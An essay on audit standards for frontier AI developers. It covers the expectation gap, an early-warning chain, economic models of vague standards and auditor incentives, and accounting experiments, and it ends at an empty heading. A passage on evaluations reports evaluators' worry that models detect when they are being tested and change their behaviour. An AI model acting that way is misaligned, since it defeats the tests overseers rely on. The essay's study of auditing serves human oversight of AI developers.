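# Audit standards for frontier AI safety practices and their capacity to give early warning

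## What a safety audit is and what early warning requires

A safety audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is an independent examination of how the company manages the risk that its models cause severe harm. The auditor compares the company's practice with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Illinois's SB 315 calls for such audits from 2028. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Whether these audits can catch a danger before it does damage depends on what the auditor must check, how the auditor must check it, and when the auditor must report it.

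The companies in question are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for such audits, defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best performance at the time, so the group of companies changes as the technology does.

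Many of these developers have published a safety framework, the company's own document on how it measures and limits severe risks from its models. These risks are usually help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and people losing control of the system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had a framework in May 2025. Each company carries out its own framework, mostly out of public view. Customers, governments and rival developers cannot easily tell whether a company follows its framework, and its own board and much of its staff may find it just as hard to tell.

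### Audits, tests, certificates and inspections

Developers call a test of a model an evaluation. Evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and analyse what it does, such as whether it can break into a computer or whether it lies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure such results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An auditor may use test results as evidence, but the audit examines the company's conduct, including whether it ran the tests it committed to on the version it then released, and what managers did with bad results.

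The field uses the word "audit" more loosely than this. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) counted tests of AI systems as one of five kinds of audit, alongside audits of training plans, deployment, security and governance. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside assessments mostly measured what models can do, and they knew of no established precedent for assessing a developer's risk culture or internal processes.

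ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines an audit as the process of gathering information and judging how far something meets specified requirements. Certification, which may follow an audit, is an independent party's statement that the requirements have been met. A certificate can only be as informative as the requirements behind it. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Certification shows that a company has the right policies and procedures, but a company with excellent paperwork can still deploy a hiring model that gives biased results.

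Government inspectors have the powers of the state. In European product regulation, for instance, the authorities spot-check goods on sale and can order recalls or fines. An audit firm normally works under a contract, sees only what the contract allows, and cannot issue orders. The contract is usually with the audited company, which chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. A newer variant is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who temporarily works inside a developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced the field's first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026.

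Audits also differ in their assurance level, the degree of confidence that the conclusion can bear given the auditor's access and depth of work. Brown explains the two levels in ISAE 3000, the international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the claim holds. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only whether anything came to light to suggest that it does not. (Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers.)

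### Three places where a standard can be vague

The term "audit standard" often covers three things, any of which can be vague. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor judges the company. The auditing standard governs how the auditor works, including evidence, tests, independence and documentation. The reporting threshold is the degree of doubt or severity at which the auditor must tell someone outside management.

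An audit needs criteria against which to judge a claim. ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report from a global accountants' body, describes the financial auditor's task as giving an opinion on whether the accounts give a "true and fair view". That phrase is broad, but detailed accounting rules support it. AI companies' claims often have no comparable rules behind them. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying a system, which an auditor could confirm with a single e-mail. ISAE 3000 requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Brown argues that by this standard nobody can audit the claim that a system "is fair", but an auditor can check whether selection rates across demographic groups stay within a stated tolerance. When the European Union began requiring audits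 of the largest online platforms, criteria for the behaviour of their algorithms were largely missing, and each audit firm wrote its own. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells audits and lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000 there, so his praise of the standard calls for some caution, though his admission that the criteria were missing is more credible.

An auditing standard can be loose even when the question auditors must answer is clear. Financial auditors in the United States must consider whether a company can stay in business. If they have serious doubts, they add a going-concern warning to the audit report, stating that the company may not survive the period ahead, usually a year. Under *AS 2415*, the rule on this from the board that oversees audits of US public companies (PCAOB), auditors need not design any procedure solely to look for such doubts. What they learn from procedures with other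 purposes should be enough. AI evaluators told NPR that no standards exist for how they work with developers or what their reports include. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days for OpenAI's Astra model and got four. It disclosed the shortfall and narrowed the scope of its work.

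Under AS 2415, a US auditor must warn when there is "substantial doubt" about a company's survival, but the standard attaches no probability to those words. FEI Daily's *PCAOB Leaves No Doubt About Going Concern* reports that when the US accounting rule-maker tied the phrase to the word "probable", some saw that as a higher bar. AS 2415 is otherwise quite exact, limiting the period to one year beyond the date of the accounts and forbidding conditional language in the warning. AI developers don't have even an equivalent phrase. The options that Homewood and colleagues list for disclosing a review's findings run from nothing at all to a detailed report, and their "minimalist" option is to acknowledge publicly that a review took place. Under that option, a reviewer could find a serious breach without outsiders learning of it.

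The distinction between rule-based and principle-based standards is related to vagueness. A rule specifies in advance what counts as compliance, such as "complete these two tests at least 20 working days before release". A principle states an aim and leaves its application to judgment, such as "test models adequately before release" (both examples are invented). An auditor can check the rule by comparing dates, but applying the principle requires the auditor to decide what is adequate and defend that decision to the company. However, the rule gives no protection against a danger its writers did not foresee, and a company can comply with its wording without serving its purpose. A principle need not be vague if guidance, precedent or professional habit has settled what satisfies it, but little of this has had time to develop for frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) divides the choice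 into how specific a requirement should be at most and who should specify it, and considers it separately for nine AI safety practices, from model evaluations to data controls.

A precise standard can still be a bad one. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own policy, while an adequacy audit checks whether that policy is good enough. Homewood and colleagues cover only compliance (they call the exercise a "review" because it is voluntary), but they mention that some developers define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed. A compliance auditor has to accept that definition. An adequacy auditor could object to it, but would need criteria from outside the company's policy, and few such criteria have been agreed on. Adequacy audits are therefore more likely to expose a bad policy, but they rely more on the auditor's judgment.

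### Early warning as a chain

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) lists four elements in its definition of *early warning system*: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and readiness to respond. If one element fails, the whole system can fail.

Early warning from an audit depends on six conditions. The problem must be in scope. The auditor must find it, recognise it as serious, and report it. The report must reach someone able to act, and that person must act before the harm occurs.

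Suppose a developer is internally using an unreleased model that can break into other companies' computers. If the developer's framework covers only public releases, the auditor has no reason to look, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use. Even then, the auditor needs time and access to find the problem. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another organisation that studies what AI systems can do. The auditor also needs some honesty from the developer, since financial audits have a weak record against deliberate fraud. An auditor who finds the evidence may still record it as a minor lapse if the audit criteria don't measure severity.

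Auditors may be reluctant to report problems at a developer they depend on, whether for fees or for other benefits. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI products give it reasons to stay on good terms with developers. The finished report may reach only the executives whose decisions caused the problem, so Brundage and colleagues propose also giving the full version to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The recipients may still do nothing. The mildest response to noncompliance that Homewood and colleagues consider involves no delay to development or release.

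An audit leads to timely action only if all six links hold. The probability of this is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where p₁ is the probability that the problem is in scope, p₂ is the probability that the auditor finds it given that it is in scope, and so on. If each link holds with probability 0.9, the audit leads to timely action about 53% of the time. If the auditor reports only 30% of serious findings and the other five links each hold with probability 0.95, the figure is about 23%, and perfecting those five links would raise it only to 30%. These numbers are made up, but whatever the values, the product cannot exceed the smallest of the six probabilities.

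Vague criteria cause problems at the scope and recognition stages of an audit, a vague auditing standard mainly at the finding stage, and a vague threshold at the reporting stage. Even if all three were precise, people with authority might not read the report or act on it.

A missed failure is a collapse that came without warning, and a false alarm is a warning that no collapse followed. Lowering the reporting threshold tends to reduce missed failures and increase false alarms. False alarms are hard to count because a warning that prompts a rescue looks the same in the records as a warning about nothing. Even a correct warning helps nobody if the lead time, which is the time between the warning and the harm, is shorter than the time it takes to respond.

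### The expectation gap

An auditor can do everything the auditing standard requires and still give no warning. Under the PCAOB's rule on going concern, the auditor is "not responsible for predicting future conditions or events". A company's failure within a year of a report that expressed no doubt does not in itself indicate poor work. Readers should not take the absence of a warning as assurance that the company will survive. Even an auditor who has found trouble must then consider management's plans for dealing with it, and if those plans remove the substantial doubt, the rule does not require a warning paragraph.

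Accountants call the difference between what an audit does and what the public assumes it does the expectation gap. Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, introduced the term in 1974, and the literature review *Audit expectation gap* credits him with it. ACCA surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries to try to measure the gap. Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role from four options, and in the United Kingdom 25% did, the same as random guessing would produce. The options were similarly worded, though, which made the question hard.

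ACCA also reports that 55% of respondents believed existing auditing standards, if followed, would prevent company failure. But the question on its chart is slightly different. It is whether companies would not fail if auditors "did their job as they should". Someone could answer yes while thinking auditors should do more than the standards require. That person would want better audits, but ACCA interprets the answer as a misunderstanding of current ones.

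Closer supervision of auditors helps when they break their standards, but not when they follow standards that never required a warning. ACCA distinguishes a knowledge gap (the public is wrong about what auditors do), a performance gap (auditors fall short of their standards) and an evolution gap (the standards fall short of what the public wants). The accounting researcher Porter's 1993 scheme, summarised in FutureLearn's *Performance gap*, adds a test of reasonableness. Under this test, standards are deficient if they don't require auditors to meet an expectation that they could meet at little extra cost.

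AI audits can be misunderstood in the same way. A developer with a narrow framework could pass a compliance audit, and the public might take that to mean its models are safe. Apollo Research listed false confidence and "safety washing" among the limits of AI auditing in 2023.

### Where the evidence comes from

Audits of frontier developers are too new to have a track record, so most of the evidence on early warning comes from older fields. Economic models show the direction in which vague standards and fees influence an auditor under stated assumptions, but rarely the size of the effect. Experiments can isolate the effect of a standard's wording by giving auditors the same case under different standards, but the conditions are artificial and the stakes are low. Studies of real changes in who chooses and pays the auditor are closer to the conditions auditors work in.

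Statistics on going-concern warnings make it possible to count missed failures and false alarms across many companies, though company failure is an unusually easy harm to date. Inquiries into financial collapses and industrial disasters can show which step failed, but not how often such failures happen, because investigators rarely write up the audits that worked. Legal texts set out what an auditor will have to do, but not how well auditors will do it. The outside reviews of AI developers made so far are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them, and the developers have largely set the terms of the reviews.

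## What economic models predict about vague standards and auditors' incentives

In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), the economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. Its two parts match the finding and reporting links of the early-warning chain. An auditor with better skills, more access and more hours finds more breaches, but whether it reports them depends largely on what it stands to lose by doing so.

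The definition is an incomplete measure of early warning because it omits false alarms and timing. An auditor who reported every suspicion would score well, and a report that arrives a week before a collapse counts as much as one that arrives a year before.

DeAngelo argued that large audit firms have stronger reasons to report problems, because a firm that covers up for one client risks losing the fees of its other clients if the cover-up comes out. This argument is less reassuring for frontier AI, where a specialist auditor would have few other clients to lose and would depend heavily on each one. A big consulting firm has thousands of clients elsewhere, but it may hope to sell the developer other services.

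### When rules beat standards

Legal economists distinguish rules from standards by when somebody fills in the content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act. A court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards, when judging what somebody did. (A standard in this sense resembles a principle-based requirement. Auditing standards can contain both kinds.)

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two mainly by cost. A rule costs more to write because lawmakers must work out the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to use because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to work out the answer itself. Rules therefore cost less overall when the same situation comes up often, since lawmakers work out the answer once for everyone, while standards cost less when situations are rare or vary a lot.

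On cost alone, standards seem to suit frontier AI better than rules, because there are few frontier developers and a detailed testing rule could go out of date quickly. But Kaplow also argued that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content they will learn only later. This is a serious problem for early warning, because a court would normally decide what an AI auditor should have reported only after harm had happened and someone had sued. A regulator could clarify the standard sooner by publishing guidance or reviewing audits every year, which would gradually turn the standard into a set of rules.

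In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates this question of timing from the question of how detailed a law is. A speed limit is a rule with almost no detail, since it treats empty and crowded roads alike. Lawmakers can therefore give auditors certainty without anticipating every danger. They could require auditors to tell the regulator whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside computer, though this would produce many reports about trivial incidents.

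### How much care people take when the law is uncertain

A vague standard makes people's compliance less reliable and can lead them to take either too little care or too much. The usual reference for this result is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out the mathematics.

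Let x be how careless someone is. Carelessness brings that person a benefit B(x), such as money saved on precautions, and causes expected harm H(x) to others. The best level for society, x\*, is where one more unit of carelessness adds as much expected harm as benefit, so B′(x\*) = H′(x\*). If the law clearly sets the limit at x\*, and anyone who exceeds it must pay for all the harm, people choose exactly x\*.

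Now suppose that nobody knows where a court will set the limit, and let Q(x) be the probability that the court finds x too careless. People then maximise B(x) − Q(x)H(x). At x\*, their gain from one more unit of carelessness is

(1 − Q)H′ − Q′H

Here (1 − Q)H′ is the part of the extra harm that the person expects not to pay for, which encourages carelessness. Q′H is the added risk of having to pay for all the harm, which encourages care. People take too little care if the whole expression is positive and too much if it is negative.

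Whether a vague standard leads to too much or too little care can depend on how vague it is. In an invented example, the expected harm at x\* is 100, the chance of liability is 50%, and one more unit of carelessness saves a person 10 but adds 10 to the harm. Under a mildly vague standard, that extra unit might raise the chance of liability by 20 percentage points. The person would then expect to pay about 25 more in damages (5 for the extra harm and 20 for the higher risk of liability), and so takes more care than is best for society. Under a very vague standard, courts' possible decisions are so spread out that the extra unit raises the chance of liability by only 2 points. The expected extra damages are then about 7, less than the 10 saved, so the person takes too little care.

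These numbers also show why heavier penalties are a crude remedy. The traditional advice is to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, which here means doubling it. Calfee and Craswell show that this is wrong when people can reduce their chance of liability by taking more care. In the example, the correct multiplier is about 1.4 under the very vague standard and 0.4 under the mildly vague one, where doubling the penalty would make an existing excess of caution worse. (The traditional advice does hold if courts charge only for harm beyond what the law permitted. Under that rule, uncertainty leads only to too little care.)

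The model assumes that people maximise profit, don't mind risk, and know the odds of each possible ruling. Later work has looked at how companies respond in practice. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that adjusting one's level of care recovers little of the loss from uncertainty. They therefore find it unsurprising that large companies lobby for clear rules, even less favourable ones. The law article *Probabilistic Compliance* is less even-handed than Calfee and Craswell, finding that lower uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions. It also finds that the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time. If that carries over to AI, a vague requirement could work reasonably well in its first year and worse after developers' lawyers have studied it.

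### Vague standards and the auditor's effort

Financial auditors have a legal duty to take due care, in addition to their professional standards. Schwartz (1998), in *Auditors' Liability, Vague Due Care, and Auditing Standards*, modelled auditors who must pay for investors' losses if a court finds them negligent, in a legal system that never defines negligence precisely. Courts therefore look to the professional standards for guidance. An auditor who does less than the standards require is negligent, so the standards set a minimum level of care.

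Vagueness in the law therefore has a benefit in Schwartz's model, because it gives courts a reason to consult the professional standards, which makes auditors' promises to follow them more credible. Courts would have no need to consult the standards if auditors had to pay for every loss regardless of fault, or if the law defined due care exactly. But the standards remove only some of the vagueness. Schwartz warns that earlier models, which assumed a clear legal duty, may have overstated how much effort liability induces.

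This benefit depends on a professional standard that courts can consult, and there is little of the kind yet for frontier AI audits. AEF-1's minimum conditions are a start, but there is no settled answer to how thoroughly an auditor should examine a developer's internal use of its models.

Willekens and Simunic (2007), in *Precision in auditing standards*, studied what happens when professional standards become vague. In their model, a company's directors first decide what quality of audit and internal controls they want, to minimise their own expected costs. The auditor then chooses how much effort to put in. If negligence by the directors or the auditor lets an accidental misstatement through, investors and creditors can recover the whole loss from either of them.

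Making a precise standard slightly vague leads auditors to work harder. Beyond a critical point, more vagueness reduces their effort, and they risk violating the standard. Beyond a second critical point, they make no effort at all. This rise and fall in effort fits Calfee and Craswell's reasoning, since extra effort protects auditors less as courts' decisions become harder to predict.

Directors respond similarly when their own legal duties become vague. While those duties are precise or only somewhat imprecise, directors demand enough audit quality to comply. As the duties become vaguer, the precision of the auditing standards starts to affect how much quality directors demand. They risk violating their duties, and eventually they demand no quality at all. An AI law that was vague about both the developer's duties and the auditor's could therefore lead a developer to order a weak audit and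 an auditor to do it badly.

Willekens and Simunic do not say how vague a real phrase such as "substantial doubt" is. They propose testing their predictions by comparing audit fees, litigation rates and the market shares of the biggest audit firms across countries, industries and periods. Their model covers only accidental misstatements, so it has little bearing on a developer that hides a problem from its auditor.

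Liability affects auditors' effort in both models, but the incentive can be weak or can even lower audit quality. Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, treats an investor's right to sue as a claim on the auditor's wealth, so an auditor with few assets has little to lose. A small nonprofit evaluator could never pay court-ordered damages for a major cyberattack or a biological attack. Rothenberg models an auditor who already fears for its reputation and shows that adding legal damages can lower the quality of the audit, because the auditor can then avoid paying by doing the minimum that auditing standards require.

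### A worked reporting decision

These models mostly concern effort, but DeAngelo's definition also requires the auditor to report what it finds. Consider an auditor who has found a serious problem and must decide whether to tell someone outside management. Let p be the chance that the problem causes a visible failure, q the chance that the auditor is then held at fault for staying silent, L the penalty, and F the income lost by reporting. An auditor who cares only about money reports if

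p × q × L > F

All the numbers in this illustration are made up, with p = 0.2, F = 5 and amounts in, say, millions of dollars. The table gives the expected penalty for silence under three standards, first with a penalty of 50 and then with stronger enforcement that doubles the penalty to 100.

| Standard | q | Expected penalty, L = 50 | Expected penalty, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule that covers the problem | 0.9 | 9 (report) | 18 (report) |
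| Vague standard | 0.3 | 3 (silence) | 6 (report) |
| Precise rule that misses the problem | 0.05 | 0.5 (silence) | 1 (silence) |

With L = 50, the auditor reports the problem only under the precise rule that covers it. Under the vague standard, the auditor can usually argue that silence was a reasonable judgment, and if the precise rule misses the problem, the auditor can show that the rule didn't require a report.

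Stronger enforcement corrects the auditor's incentive much more easily under the vague standard than under the rule that misses the problem. The auditor breaks even when L = F ÷ (p × q), which is about 83 under the vague standard and 500 under the rule. So the case for precise rules depends on how well their writers can foresee the dangers. If the rules will often miss dangers, a vague standard with serious penalties may produce more warnings.

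A regulator could also clarify the guidance. If that raised q above 0.5, the auditor would report at the original penalty. Routine checks would also be enough. If the regulator reviewed a random half of all audits, whether or not anything had gone wrong, the chance of scrutiny would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the expected penalty under the vague standard from 3 to 9. This assumes the penalty is the same when no harm has occurred, which is optimistic. The regulator could also lower F by changing who chooses and pays the auditor, as researchers did in a field trial in Gujarat, India.

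Routine checks matter most for rare disasters. If p is 0.01, the expected penalty is only 0.45 even under a precise rule that covers the problem, and the auditor stays silent. The penalty would have to exceed 555 for the auditor to report the problem, which is probably more than a small auditor owns. Penalties imposed only after a disaster are therefore weakest for the unlikely but extreme harms that AI safety audits are supposed to prevent.

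With higher penalties, the regulator will also receive many more reports about problems that would not have caused a failure. Under the vague standard with L = 50, the auditor reports only problems with more than a 33% chance of causing a visible failure. With L = 500, that threshold falls to about 3%. The formula leaves out any penalty for a mistaken report, which would raise the threshold.

The formula also assumes the auditor has already found the problem. Suppose an auditor who never looked would be at fault only 10% of the time. Not looking then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1, while finding the problem under the precise rule leads to a report that costs 5, so the auditor would rather not find it. A strict duty to report can therefore discourage auditors from searching unless the auditing standard also requires them to.

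Finally, q depends on people who judge the auditor after learning what happened next. A warning sign that seemed ambiguous in March may look obvious to a judge who knows that a disaster followed in June. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) modelled this hindsight bias in auditor liability and found that the usual remedies for excessive care, such as caps on damages, do not necessarily work when judges are biased in this way. Hindsight could make vague standards more effective than the example suggests, but it could also make reporting more defensive. The example's numbers are invented, but laboratory experiments have tested how auditors respond to precise and vague wording.

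### Paying AI auditors to catch faults

Bova et al. (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for every fault they catch could undermine the market for AI audits. Such payments are an obvious remedy if auditors lose too little by staying silent. They modelled a government that requires every AI company to use a private auditor but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. Good auditors catch unsafe companies 60% of the time in the main version of the model, and bad auditors never do. Being a good auditor costs 1 unit more than being a bad one.

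In the model, companies compete to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see how good their auditor is before they act, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is good. Over time, companies and auditors copy their peers who earn more.

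Bova et al. use the term "Adversarial Incentives" for a bounty on each unsafe company that the auditor catches. Its weakness is that companies behave safely when they see a good auditor. The good auditor then catches nobody, earns no bounty, and is 1 unit worse off than a bad auditor who spent nothing. In the long run, every auditor in the simulation stops investing in quality, and companies go back to cutting corners as they would have without any audits.

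The bounty in the main simulation is 1.2, so even if every company were unsafe, a good auditor would earn an average of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, less than the extra cost of 1. A bounty above about 1.7 would make good auditing worthwhile while companies misbehaved, but the income would still disappear once they responded.

A stronger objection is that real companies make honest mistakes, so good auditors would never run out of faults to find. But the bounty would have to be large. If 10% of companies remained unsafe by accident, the bounty would need to be nearly 17 to cover the cost of good auditing. Bova et al. also point out that bounties tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent problems.

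Under a proposed scheme called "Vigilant Incentives", the government pays every auditor, then takes the money back from any auditor that missed unsafe behaviour. In the model, with a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose companies behave safely keeps 0.2 after costs. A bad auditor, whose companies exploit the lack of scrutiny, loses the payment and ends up with 0. Good auditing therefore spreads through the market, although not completely. If companies come to behave safely all the time, auditors can become complacent without losing the payment, and unsafe behaviour may then return.

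Mixing the two schemes works badly. The system survives when bounties make up 10% of the incentives but collapses at 20%. Bova et al. warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if auditors win future work by exposing companies. They also tested fines for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster. High fines drive out bad auditors except where the risks are lowest, but good auditors might also leave the market if they didn't trust the government to spare them.

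The main model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors, whereas the frontier market has only a few developers. When Bova et al. cut the number of companies to 10, behaviour became more erratic, fewer auditors invested in quality where society needed it, and the recommended scheme reduced risk by less. They conclude that auditing may not be enough to protect society from the systems of large companies in such a market. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but this is weak evidence that the number of auditors doesn't matter, because the model contains no competition between them. The model also leaves out collusion among developers and the possibility that developers reward lenient auditors, both of which are more worrying in a small market.

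The copying assumption is doubtful too, since a handful of rich companies are more likely to plan ahead than to imitate each other. The warning about bounties depends less on this assumption, because Bova et al. get the same result when they assume everyone plans ahead. The assumption that companies can judge their auditor's quality seems more realistic for a few developers than for a large market, because those developers work closely with their auditors and see what questions the auditors ask.

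The recommended scheme requires more of the government, which must discover the unsafe behaviour that auditors missed. The model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only 30% of misses, a bad auditor would usually keep the money, and the payment would have to exceed 3.3, whereas 1 is enough when every miss is discovered. For the most severe risks, the government might learn of a miss only through the disaster. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as unsafe. Under a vague standard, an auditor facing the loss of its payment could argue that the company's conduct had been acceptable, and the government would have to prove otherwise.

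## Experiments on how auditors apply precise and vague standards

Accounting researchers have run many experiments on how professionals apply an unclear standard. A typical experiment gives participants a fictional company whose managers want a flattering accounting treatment. The researchers vary the wording of the accounting rule and measure how often participants choose or allow that treatment, which is called "aggressive". In an AI audit, the criteria correspond to the accounting rule, and a developer reports aggressively when it interprets its own safety framework in whatever way lets it release the model.

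The findings look contradictory. Auditors tend to let more through when the standard is vague, but company accountants tend to report more cautiously.

### Auditors facing a client

The most detailed figures come from Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), who surveyed 253 audit managers and partners about clients' attempts to manage earnings, which means bending the accounts towards a result that management wanted. The auditors described 515 attempts. Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, gives the share that auditors made the client correct. A standard counts as precise if it contains a numerical threshold or specifically allows or forbids the treatment. An attempt counts as structured if the client changed a contract or the timing of a deal, and as unstructured if the client only stretched a judgment or an estimate.

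| Accounting standard | Unstructured attempts corrected | Structured attempts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 39% of 292 | 33% of 21 |
| Precise | 62% of 156 | 15% of 46 |

A precise standard helped auditors considerably when the client had only stretched a judgment. But when the client had structured a deal to fit the rule, auditors almost always gave in. They were reluctant to argue that the deal's substance mattered more than its form, even when the rule came with a warning that its criteria didn't fit every case. Under vague standards, auditors often gave in because they couldn't prove the client wrong.

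Clients also structured more of their attempts under precise standards, about 23% against 7% under vague ones. Restructuring a deal costs money, and it is a poor investment if the auditor might still object. Overall, 51% of attempts were corrected under precise standards, against 39% under vague ones. If the correction rates in the table stayed the same, that advantage would disappear once clients structured about half of their attempts.

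These are auditors' recollections, and auditors can only recall attempts they noticed. The 62% also may not carry over to AI. Auditors often explained that the client seemed not to know the rule, but a frontier developer that wrote its own safety framework will usually know it better than the auditor does.

Experiments on auditors are mostly consistent with the survey's findings on vague standards. In Trompeter (1994), one of many experiments in Nelson's review, audit partners were more likely to accept an income-increasing treatment in two cases under a loosely worded standard than in a case where the standard clearly ruled it out. The cases also involved different kinds of transaction, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. In Salterio and Koonce (1997), auditors followed precedents that all supported the same treatment, but tended to side with the client when the precedents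 were mixed.

Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, studied how auditors justify such decisions. Experienced auditors had to decide whether a client could use an aggressive method under a standard that depended on whether the company could make a "reasonable estimate" of a loss. When the client posed a moderate risk of lawsuits and lost reputation, the auditors tended to allow the method and interpret the phrase in a way that supported it. When the client was riskier, they interpreted the same phrase more conservatively. An outsider who saw only the written justification could think either decision came from a neutral reading of the standard.

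Replacing a vague verbal threshold with a numerical one may not make decisions less aggressive. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) ran two experiments in which professional tax preparers worked under either a vague verbal threshold for disclosure or a stricter numerical one. Preparers with the verbal threshold used the latitude in its wording to support an aggressive position. Those with the numerical threshold rated the evidence for that position more generously, and their decisions were just as aggressive.

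The same could happen if a developer replaced "significant help with a biological attack" in its framework with a test score. The dispute would move from what "significant" means to how the developer ran the test and whether it reflects real attacks. An auditor would then need enough access to check the evidence as well as the score.

### Company accountants under a vague rule

The people who prepare a company's accounts seem to respond differently from auditors. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to classify a lease. Under accounting rules since replaced, a "capital" lease went on the balance sheet as a debt, while an "operating" lease did not. The precise US standard required capital treatment if the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life. The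 international standard required it if the lease covered "the major part" of that life. The officers reported less aggressively under the vaguer wording. They also agreed with each other more, which is surprising because the usual argument for precise rules is consistency. A strong audit committee (the part of the board that oversees the accounts) made them less aggressive under the precise standard.

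Hunter, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, partly repeated this work with 135 senior finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh, who averaged 18 years' experience. The fictional company was just short of its earnings forecast and would reach it by classifying a lease as "operating". The lease ran for seven years with an option for an eighth, so even under the 75% rule participants had to judge whether the extra year counted. They rated their decision from 1 (definitely operating, the aggressive choice) to 10 (definitely capital). Half read that executives could sell their company shares at any time, and the other half read that executives had to hold them for at least five years.

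| Wording of the standard | Shares can be sold at any time | Shares locked for five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| "75 percent or more" | 5.60 | 6.39 |
| "The major part" | 6.93 | 5.09 |

The difference in the first column is in the same direction as the 2011 result, but the evidence for it is weak. When Hunter and colleagues reduced the ratings to a choice between the two treatments, a difference this large would have arisen by chance nearly one time in ten (p = 0.095). The evidence for the reversal between the columns is stronger (p = 0.026). Hunter and colleagues suggest that executives who must hold their shares care more about keeping long-term debt off the balance sheet, and that their staff feel freer to use the flexibility of a vague standard. So the finding that vague standards make preparers careful may depend on how the company pays its executives.

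The replication also weakens the usual explanation. In the 2011 experiments, part of the effect came from officers' fear that regulators would second-guess them. Hunter and colleagues found no sign that this fear influenced decisions in any of their groups. Concern for the economic substance of the lease did seem to matter, but only in some conditions.

Another possible explanation is that the vague wording was stricter. Participants who had worked under it thought "the major part" meant 63% on average, well below 75%. The reversal survived a statistical adjustment for this, but it became weaker (p just under 0.11) when the vague group included only participants who had read the phrase as 70% to 80%. Hopkins (2019), in *Discussion of Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, also objected that the study treats precision and the contrast between principles and rules as interchangeable.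 An AI law that replaced a number with a phrase could likewise become stricter or looser by accident, depending on how people read the phrase.

Two smaller experiments described by Hunter and colleagues give some support to vague standards. Psaros and Trotman (2004) found that when participants had an incentive to leave a related company out of the group's accounts, marginally more did so under a rules-based standard than under a principles-based one. Peytcheva (2018) paid people to classify a picture as a rabbit rather than a duck. The type of guideline made no difference when the picture was clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under a principle than under a rule.

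Evidence from real companies is less encouraging. *The standard-setters' toolkit* compares retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, some of them before and after a change of standards. Neither removing bright-line thresholds nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased their use of capital leases. A finance officer in an experiment sees one borderline lease, while a real company can negotiate its leases years in advance with lawyers and auditors involved. I expect developers' compliance with a safety framework to resemble the company's situation more than the finance officer's.

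### What juries punish

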